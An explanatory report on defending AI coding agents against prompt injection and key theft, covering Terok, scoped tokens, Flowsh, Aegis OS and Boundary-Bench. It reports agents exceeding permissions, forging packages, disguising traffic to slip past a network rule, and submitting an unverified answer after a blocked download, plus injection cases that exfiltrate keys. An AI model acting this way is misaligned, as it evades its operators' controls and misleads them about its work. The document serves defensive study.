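The developer reviews the agent's work at the fourth step, and has to check only the result rather than each of the dozens of small commits the agent may have made. Vyskočil and colleagues admit that this is still a burden, and that a malicious change can be hard to spot if the agent has hidden it.

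The mirror also lets the developer check a commit for keys before it becomes public. Running a secret scanner on the mirror before each push would take little effort.

Developers should read an agent's changes before running them. If they fetch the agent's branch and run `npm test` in an ordinary terminal, the code runs outside the container, with access to their keys. Terok gives each task's working folder a name ending in `-dangerous` as a reminder that its contents may be dangerous.

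The review happens only in Terok's gatekeeping mode. In online mode, the agent pushes straight to GitHub, and the mirror just speeds up the first download. Terok's *Concepts* describes gatekeeping as the default, but the sample project file in the setup guide selects online mode, so a developer who wants the review should set gatekeeping mode explicitly.

Even in gatekeeping mode, the agent doesn't have to use the mirror. Terok's *Git Gate and Security Modes* explains that the mirror only controls which repository git contacts by default, and the agent can add another. The firewall has to block other repositories, but its standard allowlist includes git hosts. An injected instruction could presumably supply an attacker's token for one of those hosts, as the Cowork attack did for Anthropic's API. Because the host machine fetches the code, a gatekept project can often leave git hosts off the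 agent's allowlist.

Terok can also let the agent sign in with the project's SSH key, which helps with private submodules. The key stays on the host, but if it has write access to the main repository, the agent can push there and skip the review. A read-only key prevents this.

In the running example, the agent clones the small web application from the mirror and, as on GitHub's runner, gets no .env file. But the mirror contains only code, and the agent also needs the bug report. The developer could give it a read-only GitHub token through the vault, or paste in the issue's text. Text copied from the web page would probably not include the stranger's invisible instruction. The authors plan to pass issues and pull requests through the mirror too, if they can do so safely.

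### An identity for the agent

Most agents need access to more than a git repository, so the same idea has to apply to their other credentials. Letting the agent use the developer's login is the simplest option but also the worst, because the agent can then do everything the developer can.

Some evidence suggests that agents don't limit themselves to the access they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a more privileged tool in over 30 percent of cases, although a less privileged one would have worked. It is safer to assume that an agent will use whatever access its credentials provide.

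Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of the consultancy KloudStax, recommends giving each agent its own identity. In the interview *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (Zorz, 2026), Thakker suggests that when an agent works for one person, each request should carry both the agent's identity and the person's. The agent can then do only what both are allowed to do, and the logs record both identities. For example, if a developer can delete a database but the agent's identity can only read it, the agent cannot delete it on the developer's behalf.

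Thakker also suggests separate permissions for proposing a change and applying it, for example when an agent works on a company's servers. Terok's mirror separates the two for code changes.

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer service accounts, which are identities for programs instead of people. According to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026), each account has its own roles and audit log entries. If each agent has its own service account, the log shows whose credential a thief used, whereas an investigator can't easily tell which agent leaked a shared API key.

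An identity that lasts for months shouldn't hold every permission the agent has ever needed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to tie permissions to the current task instead of a persistent agent identity. Developers can do this and still keep one identity for the logs by giving each task its own narrow token.

### Keys that the agent's code can read

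In its guidance for developers who provide their own sandboxes, OpenAI assumes that code written by the agent can read any key in its environment, so it recommends putting a key there that can do very little.

In this setup, OpenAI runs the agent program and the model on its own servers. A small program called the executor runs in the developer's sandbox and carries out commands. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes two keys:

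| | Application key | Environment key |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In the developer's application, outside the sandbox | In the sandbox, where the agent's code can read it |
| What it permits | Managing agent sessions and calling the model | Connecting an environment to OpenAI |
| Other permissions | Access to stored credentials, if the application needs it | None |

If an injected instruction made the agent send the environment key to a stranger, the stranger couldn't use it to call a model at the developer's expense. The key still authorises a connection, though, so OpenAI advises keeping it out of code and logs and revoking it when necessary.

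OpenAI's *Sandbox security* also explains that a secrets manager, which is an encrypted store for keys, protects a key only until something copies it into the agent's environment. For other companies' services, OpenAI recommends a broker that adds the key outside that environment.

*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, also recommends starting each sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the task needs, preferably as short-lived tokens from a broker. A hijacked agent could then misuse the credentials for that task, but not all the credentials on the developer's machine.

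NVIDIA lists this as a recommended control. Its mandatory controls limit network connections, writing files outside the project and changing the agent's configuration. Like Terok, NVIDIA's guidance seems aimed primarily at attackers who want to take over the machine, but it warns that exposed secrets remain a risk even with network controls in place.

The same guidance recommends deleting and rebuilding sandboxes regularly, and suggests doing so weekly for virtual machines, because old sandboxes collect cached logins and code from earlier projects. Over time, a sandbox may also accumulate keys that the developer has forgotten.

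### A year-long key and a one-hour token

Suppose a company called Acme has 200 private repositories of 500 megabytes each, including `acme/shop`, its web application. A developer with access to all of them gives an agent a GitHub token, and the token leaks.

In the first case, the credential is a classic personal access token that can read and write code and expires after a year. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* says a classic token covers the user's personal repositories and every repository they can access in their organisations. A one-year limit is fairly careful, since GitHub's *Enforcing policies for personal access tokens in your enterprise* notes that these tokens don't have to expire at all.

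In the second case, the company has registered a GitHub App, which is an identity for a program. The app requests an installation token for `acme/shop` that can only read code and issues. According to GitHub, the token expires after one hour.

| | Classic token | Installation token |
|---|---|---|
| Private repositories exposed | 200, plus the developer's own | 1 |
| Can the thief change code? | Yes | No |
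| Longest useful life | 8,760 hours | 1 hour |
| Time to copy everything at 10 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours | 50 seconds |
| Whose identity the thief uses | The developer's | The app's |

Multiplying repositories by hours gives a rough measure of exposure. The classic token comes to 200 × 8,760 = 1,752,000 repository-hours, and the installation token to 1. The ratio exaggerates the difference in harm, because a thief does most of the damage early. But it helps to look at scope and lifetime separately:

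- **A one-hour token for all 200 repositories.** At 10 megabytes a second, the thief could copy 36 gigabytes in the hour, or 72 repositories.
- **A year-long token for one repository.** The thief could copy that repository, then return for every change anyone made to it until the token expired.

So a narrow scope does more to limit what a quick thief takes, and a short life stops the thief from coming back.

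The company might never notice either leak. According to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*, GitHub automatically revokes a valid token if someone pushes it to a public repository or gist, and the owner may see an entry in their security log. A thief who keeps the token private doesn't trigger this check.

The company could also look for unusual activity. According to GitHub's *Fine-grained PATs are now generally available* (2025), administrators who suspect a particular token can filter an enterprise's audit log by it. But if the developer also uses the classic token for their own work, the thief's requests may look much like theirs. The app should only be reading one repository during the agent's tasks, so a download at 3 a.m. would stand out more. Few companies would spot it before the app's token expired, an hour after it was issued. They would no longer need to revoke the token,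 but they would still need to check the log for what the thief had copied and replace any keys stored in that code.

The installation token is this narrow only if the developer specifies repositories and permissions when requesting it. Both fields are optional. Without them, the token covers every repository and permission the app has, which at Acme could mean all 200 repositories.

### Spending caps and revocation

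A stolen model key usually costs its owner money, so a spending cap limits the loss. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which notify the developer but let requests continue, from hard limits, which make further requests fail. A developer who sets only an alert could still get a large bill.

Hard limits apply to a whole organisation or to one project. A separate project for the agent is better, because a thief who reached an organisation-wide limit would also cut off the company's own applications. If the project limit is $200 a month, a thief with a stolen key can spend about $200 each month, because the limit resets monthly, until someone revokes the key. The bill can go slightly over the limit because enforcement takes a little time.

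Rotation, or replacing keys on a schedule, limits how long a stolen key works even if nobody notices the leak. If a company replaces a key every 30 days and theft is equally likely on any day, a stolen copy works for 15 days on average. By comparison, some secrets in GitGuardian's study still worked after four years.

Anyone who finds a leaked GitHub token can report it through an interface that revokes it immediately. The interface accepts personal tokens and several other kinds. GitHub doesn't require the reporter to log in, which makes reporting easier but also means it can't tell the owner who sent the report. Many services have nothing like this, so developers should know in advance where to revoke each key and what will stop working when they do.

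### Why narrow, short-lived tokens are hard to get

Many services offer only coarse permissions. GitHub's newer fine-grained personal tokens can be limited to a single repository, but users can't use them to contribute to public repositories where they aren't members. A single token also can't cover two organisations or access GitHub's package service. Someone who contributes to other people's open-source projects may therefore need a classic token, which grants broader access.

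Anthropic offers short-lived tokens in place of API keys. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* says that by default they last an hour and give the same access as an API key for the same workspace (a division of the customer's account). For services that accept only permanent keys, Thakker says a proxy is the only way to keep the key away from the agent.

A short-lived token also needs something to issue it. For Anthropic's and OpenAI's tokens, the process starts with an identity provider, a service that confirms the identity of the program making the request. Cloud platforms and GitHub Actions have one built in. For example, OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* shows how to accept only workflow runs from the main branch of one repository.

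A laptop usually has no equivalent. Anthropic's *Authentication* still suggests permanent API keys for local development, where many people run coding agents. Anthropic has a login command for interactive use, but the agent may be able to read any login the command saves.

Some open-source tools limit an agent's credentials. Mino runs agents in containers with cloud tokens that last one to 12 hours. fnox's *GitHub App* describes how fnox creates GitHub tokens for chosen repositories.

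The developer also has to protect the issuer's own secret. A GitHub App uses a private key to request tokens, and anyone with that key can keep requesting new ones. fnox has a setting that keeps the key out of the agent's command, but the agent must also be unable to read it elsewhere on the machine. Thakker warns about refresh tokens, which let a program replace an expired token without logging in again. If one is stored beside a one-hour token, a thief who steals both gets long-term access despite the short expiry.

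An old API key can also keep a developer from switching to short-lived tokens without anyone noticing. Anthropic's software uses an API key in the environment before it tries the short-lived method. If a developer sets up the new tokens but forgets to remove `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`, everything still works, but with the permanent key. The command `ant auth status` shows which credential is active. Codex gives the short-lived method priority if either of its settings is present.

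Tying tokens to a machine can make them useless if stolen. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping each agent's key in hardware that won't export it, much as passkeys do for people. A prompt-injected agent could still ask the hardware to approve a request, so the proposal adds human approval for individual actions.

Finally, an hour is long enough for an automated attacker to steal data. In the case Microsoft disclosed, an attacker's agent went from searching for a secret to copying data in five minutes. Anthropic's tokens can last as little as one minute, but a shorter lifetime offers little protection if a hijacked agent can renew its token.

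*Lingering Authority* (2026) proposes ending each permission when the step that needed it is over. In one example, an agent carries a timeout setting from one source file to another. The paper's control program, PORTICO, grants access to the second file only when the agent reaches that part of the task, and revokes it afterwards. The developer has to declare in advance which files the task might need, so this approach suits planned changes better than bugs whose cause is still unknown.

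## Flowsh: deciding by what a command has read

PORTICO grants access step by step, so the developer has to predict which files each step will need. Information-flow control lets an agent read a secret and then limits where the agent can send data, so the developer doesn't have to plan access in advance. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the shell. Its prototype can allow a request and later refuse the same request because the agent has read a key in between.

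### Two labels and a rule for combining them

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a June 2026 post by a team that includes several of Flowsh's designers, describes the method in three steps. The system labels all the data an agent takes in, carries the labels over to whatever the agent makes from that data, and checks them before the agent acts. Ordinary code does this check, so an injected instruction can't override it.

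A label has two parts. Integrity is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and text that a stranger could have written is untrusted. Confidentiality is the set of people or services that may read the data, which for public data is everyone. When two pieces of data mix, the result is trusted only if both were, and only readers on both lists may see it:

(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (*i*, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂), where *i* = T only if *i*₁ = *i*₂ = T

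Suppose only Alex and Priya may read one email, and only Alex and Marco may read another. An agent that has read both can send its summary only to Alex.

Flowsh computes a label for each shell command by combining the labels of everything that might have influenced it:

label of command = label of agent's context ⊔ labels of all files opened ⊔ labels of all servers contacted

Kim and colleagues tested a policy that allows a request if the command's label is trusted or if the destination is one of the permitted readers. It therefore blocks a request only when untrusted text may have influenced the command and the command has also read data the destination isn't permitted to receive.

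### How Flowsh monitors a command

Each command goes through these steps:

1. Flowsh starts the command in a new bubblewrap sandbox and gives it the label of the agent's context, which reflects what the agent has read so far.
2. A monitor inside the Linux kernel records every file that the command or its child processes open. Flowsh adds each file's label to the command's label.
3. A proxy with TLS interception handles all network traffic. When the command contacts a server, Flowsh adds that server's label before any response arrives.
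4. Before the proxy forwards a request, Flowsh pauses the command, catches up on any unprocessed file records and checks the policy. If the policy forbids the request, the program gets an error and the command continues.
5. Changes to files go into a temporary layer. When the command ends, Flowsh checks them against a similar policy, which protects files such as git hooks. It then applies all the changes, or asks for approval and discards them all if the answer is no.
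6. Flowsh gives the command's final label to its output and to every file it changed.

The monitor uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel. It identifies files by their internal number rather than their name, so it still recognizes .env when a command opens it through a link. If the monitor loses a record because too many arrive at once, Flowsh assumes the command may have read any file and gives the command the most restrictive label.

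Flowsh stores each label with the file, so the label survives a restart. If an agent copies a key into notes.txt on Monday, a command that opens notes.txt on Tuesday still gets the secret label. The label also stays the same if the agent encodes, encrypts or splits the key, any of which can defeat a scanner that searches for patterns.

The policy also covers requests that only fetch a page. Kim and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI agents with permission only to read the web wrote to a public wiki.

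### The same request with and without .env

In the running example, suppose the developer has labelled the application's source code and the installed programs as trusted and public. The .env file is trusted, but only the developer may read it. Responses from GitHub are public and untrusted, since anyone can write an issue. The agent fetches the issue from GitHub's public interface without logging in.

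In a comment, the stranger asks the agent to send data to the stranger's server. When the agent tries to send it, it has opened only source code in the first run, but has also opened .env in the second.

| Step | Label without .env | Label with .env |
|---|---|---|
| The task starts | (T, everyone) | (T, everyone) |
| The agent fetches the issue | (U, everyone) | (U, everyone) |
| The agent opens the login code | (U, everyone) | (U, everyone) |
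| The agent opens .env | Skipped | (U, developer) |
| The agent contacts the stranger's server | **Allowed** | **Blocked** |

Flowsh allows the request in the first run, even though it goes to an attacker, because the agent has read only public code and a public comment and so has no secret to send. An allowlist would block both requests, along with any unlisted documentation site that the agent might need.

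The result is the same if the agent runs `npm test` instead of printing .env. The monitor records that the test process opened the file, which a rule that checks only the command's text would miss. Any request the tests then make to the stranger's server fails.

Unfortunately, so does the application's legitimate call to its model provider. To permit it, the developer can add the provider to the readers of .env and to the policy for the provider's address. Like `injectHosts` in Claude Code, this ties a key to the server it is meant for. But Flowsh labels a whole server, not an account on it. If the provider also stores files, an injected instruction could upload the key to an attacker's account there, as in the Cowork theft.

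In a third run, the agent opens .env without having read the issue. The label is (T, developer), and the policy allows the request to any server. Only trusted input could have led to the request, so the user presumably wants it. This reasoning is known as robust declassification.

That assumption fails in two cases from earlier sections. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the attacker's instructions arrived as the user's own prompt, so Flowsh would probably have treated them as trusted. No attacker was involved when the coding assistant exposed passwords after failing to find its configuration file. Kim and colleagues point out that users can remove the exception for trusted commands, though they would then get more approval requests. A developer could also label only .env as untrusted. Any command that opened the file would then be unable to contact a server outside the file's list of readers,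 whatever else the agent had read.

### The evaluation

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with one model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on two sets of tasks:

- **Knowledge tasks.** These are 17 office and coding jobs in a simulated workplace, such as sorting GitHub issues or scheduling a meeting from emails. From the 11 that involve untrusted text, the researchers built 19 attacks. Eight try to send private data to an attacker's server, and 11 try to overwrite a file that would later run code.
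- **Terminal-Bench 2.0.** This public benchmark has 89 tasks that agents do in a shell. It contains no attacks.

They ran every task three times under each defence. For the attacks, they assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls everything the model produces once the attacker's text reaches it. The results therefore don't depend on how well GPT-6.2 Sol resists injections.

The paper compares Flowsh with four baselines. The lax sandbox allows everything. The standard sandbox combines two of Claude Code's configurations, with protected files and an allowlist of common development sites. The strict sandbox blocks all file writes and permits only package registries. Naive IFC is information-flow control without a monitor, so it must treat every shell command's output as both untrusted and secret.

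First, a simulated approver that never made a mistake answered every approval request:

| Defence | Knowledge tasks completed | Requests per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Requests per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Naive IFC | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
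| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

No attack succeeded under any of the defences tested. The strict sandbox blocked the attacks without asking anyone, and with the other defences the approver refused every action that an attack had influenced. In 39 of 45 attack runs with Flowsh, the first request the approver saw was the attack itself. That should help with approval fatigue, although Kim and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether people make better decisions with Flowsh's information.

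The reduction in approval requests would probably be smaller in practice. The lax and standard sandboxes required approval for every shell command, even to read a file. Claude Code's sandbox can approve such commands automatically, but the study has no baseline that does this. The Terminal-Bench task files were also all labelled public, so Flowsh had fewer grounds for requesting approval than it would on a machine full of keys.

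In the second setting, nobody was available to approve anything, as in an automated workflow:

| Defence | Knowledge tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 94.1% | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
| Naive IFC | 35.3% | 21.3% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

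Flowsh blocked every attack, but it completed fewer knowledge tasks than the standard sandbox. Nearly all of the difference came from tasks that needed both untrusted and private data. Flowsh completed only 6 of the 27 runs of those tasks, but all 24 of the other runs. Fixing a bug reported in a public issue is the same kind of task when the application needs a key.

The standard sandbox's three failures were repeats of a single attack, which overwrote an editor's configuration file. The sandbox stopped every attempt to steal data, because those attempts all sent data to an attacker's own server, which an allowlist is good at blocking. Flowsh should be better at stopping leaks through a permitted site such as GitHub, because its decisions depend on the data as well as the destination, but the experiment included no such attacks.

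Flowsh also slows the agent down. A shell command took 412 to 982 milliseconds, compared with 61 to 78 in the lax sandbox. Whole tasks took 17 to 34 percent longer and used 17 to 55 percent more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

### When labels spread too far

Labels can only become more restrictive as data mixes, which leads to what researchers call label creep. If an agent reads one stranger's comment and one secret file in the morning, everything it writes that afternoon may be labeled untrusted and secret, even if neither source influenced it.

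Several features of Flowsh limit it:

- **Late checks.** Reading a secret is always possible unless the sandbox forbids it. Flowsh objects only when a command tries to send data or change a protected file.
- **Separate commands.** A command's label covers only the agent's context and that command's inputs. If a test opens .env but the agent doesn't read the test's output, the next command can start without the secret label.
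- **Hidden text.** The agent can keep untrusted output in a variable and have a second model, which has no shell, answer questions about it. The main model never reads the text, so its own label doesn't change. The method builds on Fides, an earlier agent planner that *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* introduced.

Flowsh is still fairly coarse. It treats opening a file as reading all of it, and it assumes every input to a command affects every file the command changes. If a script writes a public report and then opens .env, Flowsh labels the report as secret.

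*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system from Google DeepMind that tracks some transfers more precisely. When a command copies one file to another, Tether carries the label from the first file to the second without changing the agent's own label. In the paper's example, the agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and denies the second. On two coding-agent benchmarks, it blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped 2.3 and 5.0 percent of harmless runs. The scope excludes attacks that break no data-flow rule and activity that Tether can't trace, such as database queries.

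In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 5 to 20 agents in which nobody could lower a sensitivity label. Fewer steps ended up sensitive when there were more agents, when agents could pass data directly to each other, and when one agent handled most of the sensitive work. But more agents also meant more connections to monitor, and no arrangement completely stopped sensitive labels from spreading.

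Another approach is to estimate which inputs affected the output and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the label creep this way in a test with a small model, Qwen3-8B, but missed a real flow in 3.9 percent of episodes. That rate seems too high to protect an API key, because one missed label may be enough to leak it.

Sometimes a person has to make an exception. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes declassification, which releases particular secret data, from endorsement, which treats particular untrusted data as trusted. A Flowsh user can do either by changing a file's label with a program outside the sandbox. The agent can't, because Flowsh discards any label that a sandboxed command writes. The user can also approve a blocked request, which permits that one flow for one command and leaves the labels unchanged.

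In the running example, the bug fix is untrusted because the agent wrote it after reading the stranger's comment. Running the tests in a new session still combines untrusted code with a secret key. The developer can read the fix, mark the file as trusted and then run the tests. This review is much like the one in Terok's git mirror.

### What Flowsh trusts and what it can't observe

Flowsh trusts the user's computer outside the agent, including any program there that can change labels, and it depends on those labels being correct. The evaluation labelled everything from package registries as trusted, which would have included a malicious package like the one in s1ngularity. If that package's install script opened a key file that the developer had also marked as trusted, the policy would let the script send the key anywhere. Labelling registries as untrusted closes this gap, but then every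 test that loads a package and opens .env needs approval to contact a server outside the file's list of readers.

The label formula covers files and servers but not environment variables. Flowsh could therefore miss a key that the developer loaded into the shell, unless the developer removes the key or labels the agent's whole context secret.

Flowsh's monitor covers only shell commands. The agent's own file and web tools have to report labels through a separate library, and something else has to label the results from MCP servers. The monitor also doesn't control what the agent program sends to its model, so a key the agent prints still reaches the model provider.

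Flowsh closes some routes for leaks by blocking channels it can't monitor. It doesn't support UDP, a protocol that DNS lookups and some web traffic use, and it ends all background processes when a command finishes. Of Flowsh's 86 failed Terminal-Bench runs, 21 failed because they needed a server or virtual machine to keep running.

### Aegis OS and the state of the code

Unlike Flowsh, *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) doesn't base its decisions on what the agent has read. Each agent gets its own proxy connection, so the proxy can identify which agent sent a request, and an agent can't impersonate another by changing a header. As in OpenShell, the agent holds only placeholders, and the proxy inserts a real key if the domain, method and path all match that key's rules. The proxy also scans the address and up to 64 kibibytes of the body for secrets. Aegis OS blocked all 80 attacks that Zhao wrote for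 it, and switching off any one component let through attacks of the kind that component was meant to stop. These results show that the components work as designed, but they are weaker evidence about attacks Zhao didn't think of. Zhao acknowledges that an agent could still send source code or an encoded secret to an address where it has permission to write. Flowsh could block that request if the agent had read both a stranger's text and private data, but Aegis OS is better at keeping the key from the agent.

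Neither system is ready for everyday use. Kim and colleagues describe Flowsh as a prototype. It runs on Ubuntu 26.04 with an agent program they built for the study, and their paper doesn't link to the code. Developers can try the general method through an experimental setting in GitHub's Copilot CLI, but Microsoft says the setting covers only selected tools from GitHub's MCP server. Microsoft has also released an open-source gateway that labels results from other MCP servers.

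The Aegis OS code is public, and its installer supports Claude Code, Codex and Google's Antigravity. The developer has to disable the agent's built-in shell and file tools or intercept them with a hook, since Aegis OS can't protect commands that don't go through it. Checking or adding keys in ordinary HTTPS traffic also requires TLS interception.

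## Boundary-Bench: what restrictions cost in finished work

A control that refuses harmful actions usually stops some legitimate work too, as ShellPlan and Flowsh did in their developers' tests. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured this loss for more ordinary restrictions: no administrator rights, a read-only file system and an allowlist. They built Boundary-Bench for their August 2026 experiment. It is an open-source plugin that adds restrictions to an existing benchmark, so the same agent can attempt the same tasks with and without them.

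### Twelve pairings and three policy levels

Davidovich and colleagues tested 12 pairings of a model and an agent program on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. OpenAI's models ran in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code, and Grok 4.5 in xAI's Grok Build. Four other models ran in Terminus-2. Each pairing attempted every task three times at each of three policy levels, for 9,612 runs in all.

| | Unrestricted | Non-root | Strict |
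|---|---|---|---|
| User account | Root, the Linux administrator | Ordinary user | Ordinary user with no way to gain privileges |
| Writable files | All | Whatever an ordinary user can write | Working, temporary and cache folders only |
| Network | Open | Open | 205 allowed domains |

Davidovich and colleagues call the strict level "NIST-derived high" because its restrictions follow a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. The allowlist is adapted from the default list of the web version of Claude Code. The reference solutions for the tasks use 30 domains in total, 21 of which aren't on the list. The researchers deliberately didn't add them, because fitting the allowlist to the test would have understated how much the restrictions reduce finished work.

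The operating system enforces the limits, and every process the agent starts inherits them. At the strict level, a proxy returns an error for requests to unlisted domains, and a firewall rule rejects any connection that doesn't go through the proxy. Root owns the proxy, so the agent can't reconfigure it.

Before each run, probes tried the forbidden operations, tested workarounds such as nested shells and direct IP addresses, and confirmed that permitted operations still worked. If a required probe failed, the researchers discarded the attempt and started again in a new sandbox. A check like this would probably have caught the early sandbox-runtime bug that left the network open when the allowlist was empty.

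Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they encountered each one as an ordinary system error, such as "permission denied". Describing the rules would have made the results harder to interpret, because instructions alone can change an agent's work. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), adding a file of rules cut Codex CLI's score on hidden tests from 99.0 to 67.7 percent, while three other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex CLI passed every test when the file was neutral, so the content of the rules seems to have caused the drop.

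In practice, though, a developer can tell the agent which hosts are open, and that would probably prevent some failed attempts. The measured losses in finished work may therefore be a little high for a well-documented setup.

### Success lost and money spent

The study uses two measures. The success rate, *SR*, is the percentage of runs that pass the task's official tests. The cost, *C*, is the mean amount spent on the model per task. For each pairing, the changes are:

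Δ*SR* = *SR*(strict) − *SR*(unrestricted)

Δ*C* = 100 × (*C*(strict) − *C*(unrestricted)) / *C*(unrestricted)

Grok 4.5 passed 82.0 percent of its unrestricted runs and 74.9 percent of its strict ones. One pass through all 89 tasks cost $46.20 without restrictions and $123.49 with them. The number of tasks is the same in both cases, so the totals give the same percentage as the means:

Δ*SR* = 74.9 − 82.0 = −7.1 percentage points

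Δ*C* = 100 × (123.49 − 46.20) / 46.20 = +167.3 percent

Every pairing lost success and cost more at the strict level:

| Model | Success, unrestricted | Success, non-root | Success, strict | Change in cost, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | +29% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | +23% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | +16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | +21% |
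| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | +33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | +19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | +35% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | +47% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | +31% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | +34% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | +36% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | +167% |

Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, while its cost rose 21.4 percent. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose by far the most in percentage terms. Grok 4.5 still cost less per passed task, at about $1.85 (up from $0.63), compared with $2.82 for Sonnet 5 (up from $1.74).

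Small differences are unreliable because each task had only three trials and these changes have no confidence intervals. Four pairings did slightly better at the strict level than at the non-root level, even though the strict level only adds restrictions. A gap of about two points is therefore probably noise, but the gap between losing 7 points and losing 18 is harder to attribute to noise.

The results also depend on which harness runs the model. When Davidovich and colleagues ran Grok 4.5 in Codex, it lost 13.9 points instead of 7.1, and its cost roughly doubled.

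### Impossible tasks, timeouts and wrong answers

Some of the lost tasks were impossible under the strict policy. The researchers replayed each task's reference solution with the restrictions on. The original solution still worked for 50 tasks, and they wrote a new one that obeyed the policy for another 32. The policy ruled out the remaining seven. Six require writing to a protected location, for example to install a program in `/usr/local/bin`. The seventh needs a file from Hugging Face, which isn't on the allowlist.

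On the 82 solvable tasks, average success fell by 7.4 points, so the seven impossible tasks explain about half of the overall loss. The runs on solvable tasks ended as follows, leaving out a few that failed because of provider or test errors:

| How the run ended | Unrestricted | Strict | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 72.5% | 65.1% | −7.4 |
| Timeout | 12.0% | 16.4% | +4.4 |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | +2.7 |
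| Early stop | 2.4% | 2.7% | +0.3 |

The agents rarely gave up. About 59 percent of the added failures were timeouts, and 37 percent were wrong solutions. Terminus-2 accounted for most of the extra timeouts, while the Codex pairings mostly added wrong solutions. A wrong solution is often worse for a developer than a timeout, because it looks finished.

A few solutions marked wrong were correct. One task asks for a working copy of the SQLite database program, but its official test checked only the place where root would normally put it. All 36 strict runs failed that test. When the researchers let the test also check the folder named in the task, 80.6 percent of the runs passed. They corrected five tests this way, and some failed runs then passed on two of them. The table of pairings uses the original tests, so it slightly overstates the losses.

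A third of the strict runs with complete records included at least one blocked action. Network refusals were the most common type. Runs with at least one network refusal averaged 10.5, and one run had 171. The researchers estimate that 62 percent of network refusals were repeat attempts to reach a host the proxy had already refused, although package installers often retry automatically.

Davidovich and colleagues read 200 strict runs by GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks to see how blocked agents spent the extra money. The median cost had roughly tripled on both tasks, and 97 percent of the increase came from workarounds, such as building missing tools from source or finding substitute data. The workarounds kept success at 84 percent on one task, but on the other it fell from 90 to 29 percent at about the same extra cost.

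On the Hugging Face task, 13 runs passed by submitting the expected number. In the one run the paper describes, the proxy blocked the download and the agent submitted the number without counting anything. The model may have memorised the answer during training, but a developer who read only the agent's final report would have had no reason to doubt the number.

### How much of the cost comes from egress rules

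The strict level changes the network, the files and the privileges together, so its results can't be attributed to egress rules alone. Across the 12 pairings, the success rate averaged 73.7 percent without restrictions, 61.4 percent at the non-root level and 59.4 percent at the strict level. Most of the drop therefore came from removing root access, before any allowlist applied.

The two-point drop may understate the effect of an allowlist, because a task that already fails when the agent can't install software can't fail a second time because of the network. The 32 tasks that needed a new solution give a better idea of the network rules' effect. The rules were the only obstacle to the original solution in 6 of these tasks, one of several obstacles in 11, and no obstacle in 15.

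How much a network restriction reduces finished work also depends heavily on what the machine already has installed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) let agents connect only to their model's address, a far tighter rule than allowing 205 domains. Claude Opus 5 still solved 99.4 percent of 642 software tasks, so the rule can have lowered its score by at most 0.6 points. Sonnet 5 solved 93.2 percent. These tasks come in prepared containers, whereas Terminal-Bench tasks often start with installing something. The researchers had also repaired or removed many faulty tasks.

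Even so, some agents that couldn't download a package forged one. Gemini also disguised a request to a package host as traffic to its model, but the network rule blocked it.

### Lost work and prevented leaks in the same runs

Boundary-Bench measures lost work, not prevented leaks, and its strict level isn't well suited to protecting keys. The agent can read files as before. The allowlist includes GitHub's API, its site for publishing snippets and every subdomain of amazonaws.com, where any customer of Amazon's cloud can receive files. In the running example, the proxy would block the stranger's own server, but the agent could read .env and upload it to the stranger's storage at Amazon. A policy that closed these routes would probably reduce finished work more than the study's policy did.

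Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, measured harm and lost work together. Their attacks tried to send out a fake secret or change a protected file, and half of the harmless tasks required an upload to an approved service. They tested five setups with one open-weight model:

| Setup | Harmful attack runs | Harmless tasks completed |
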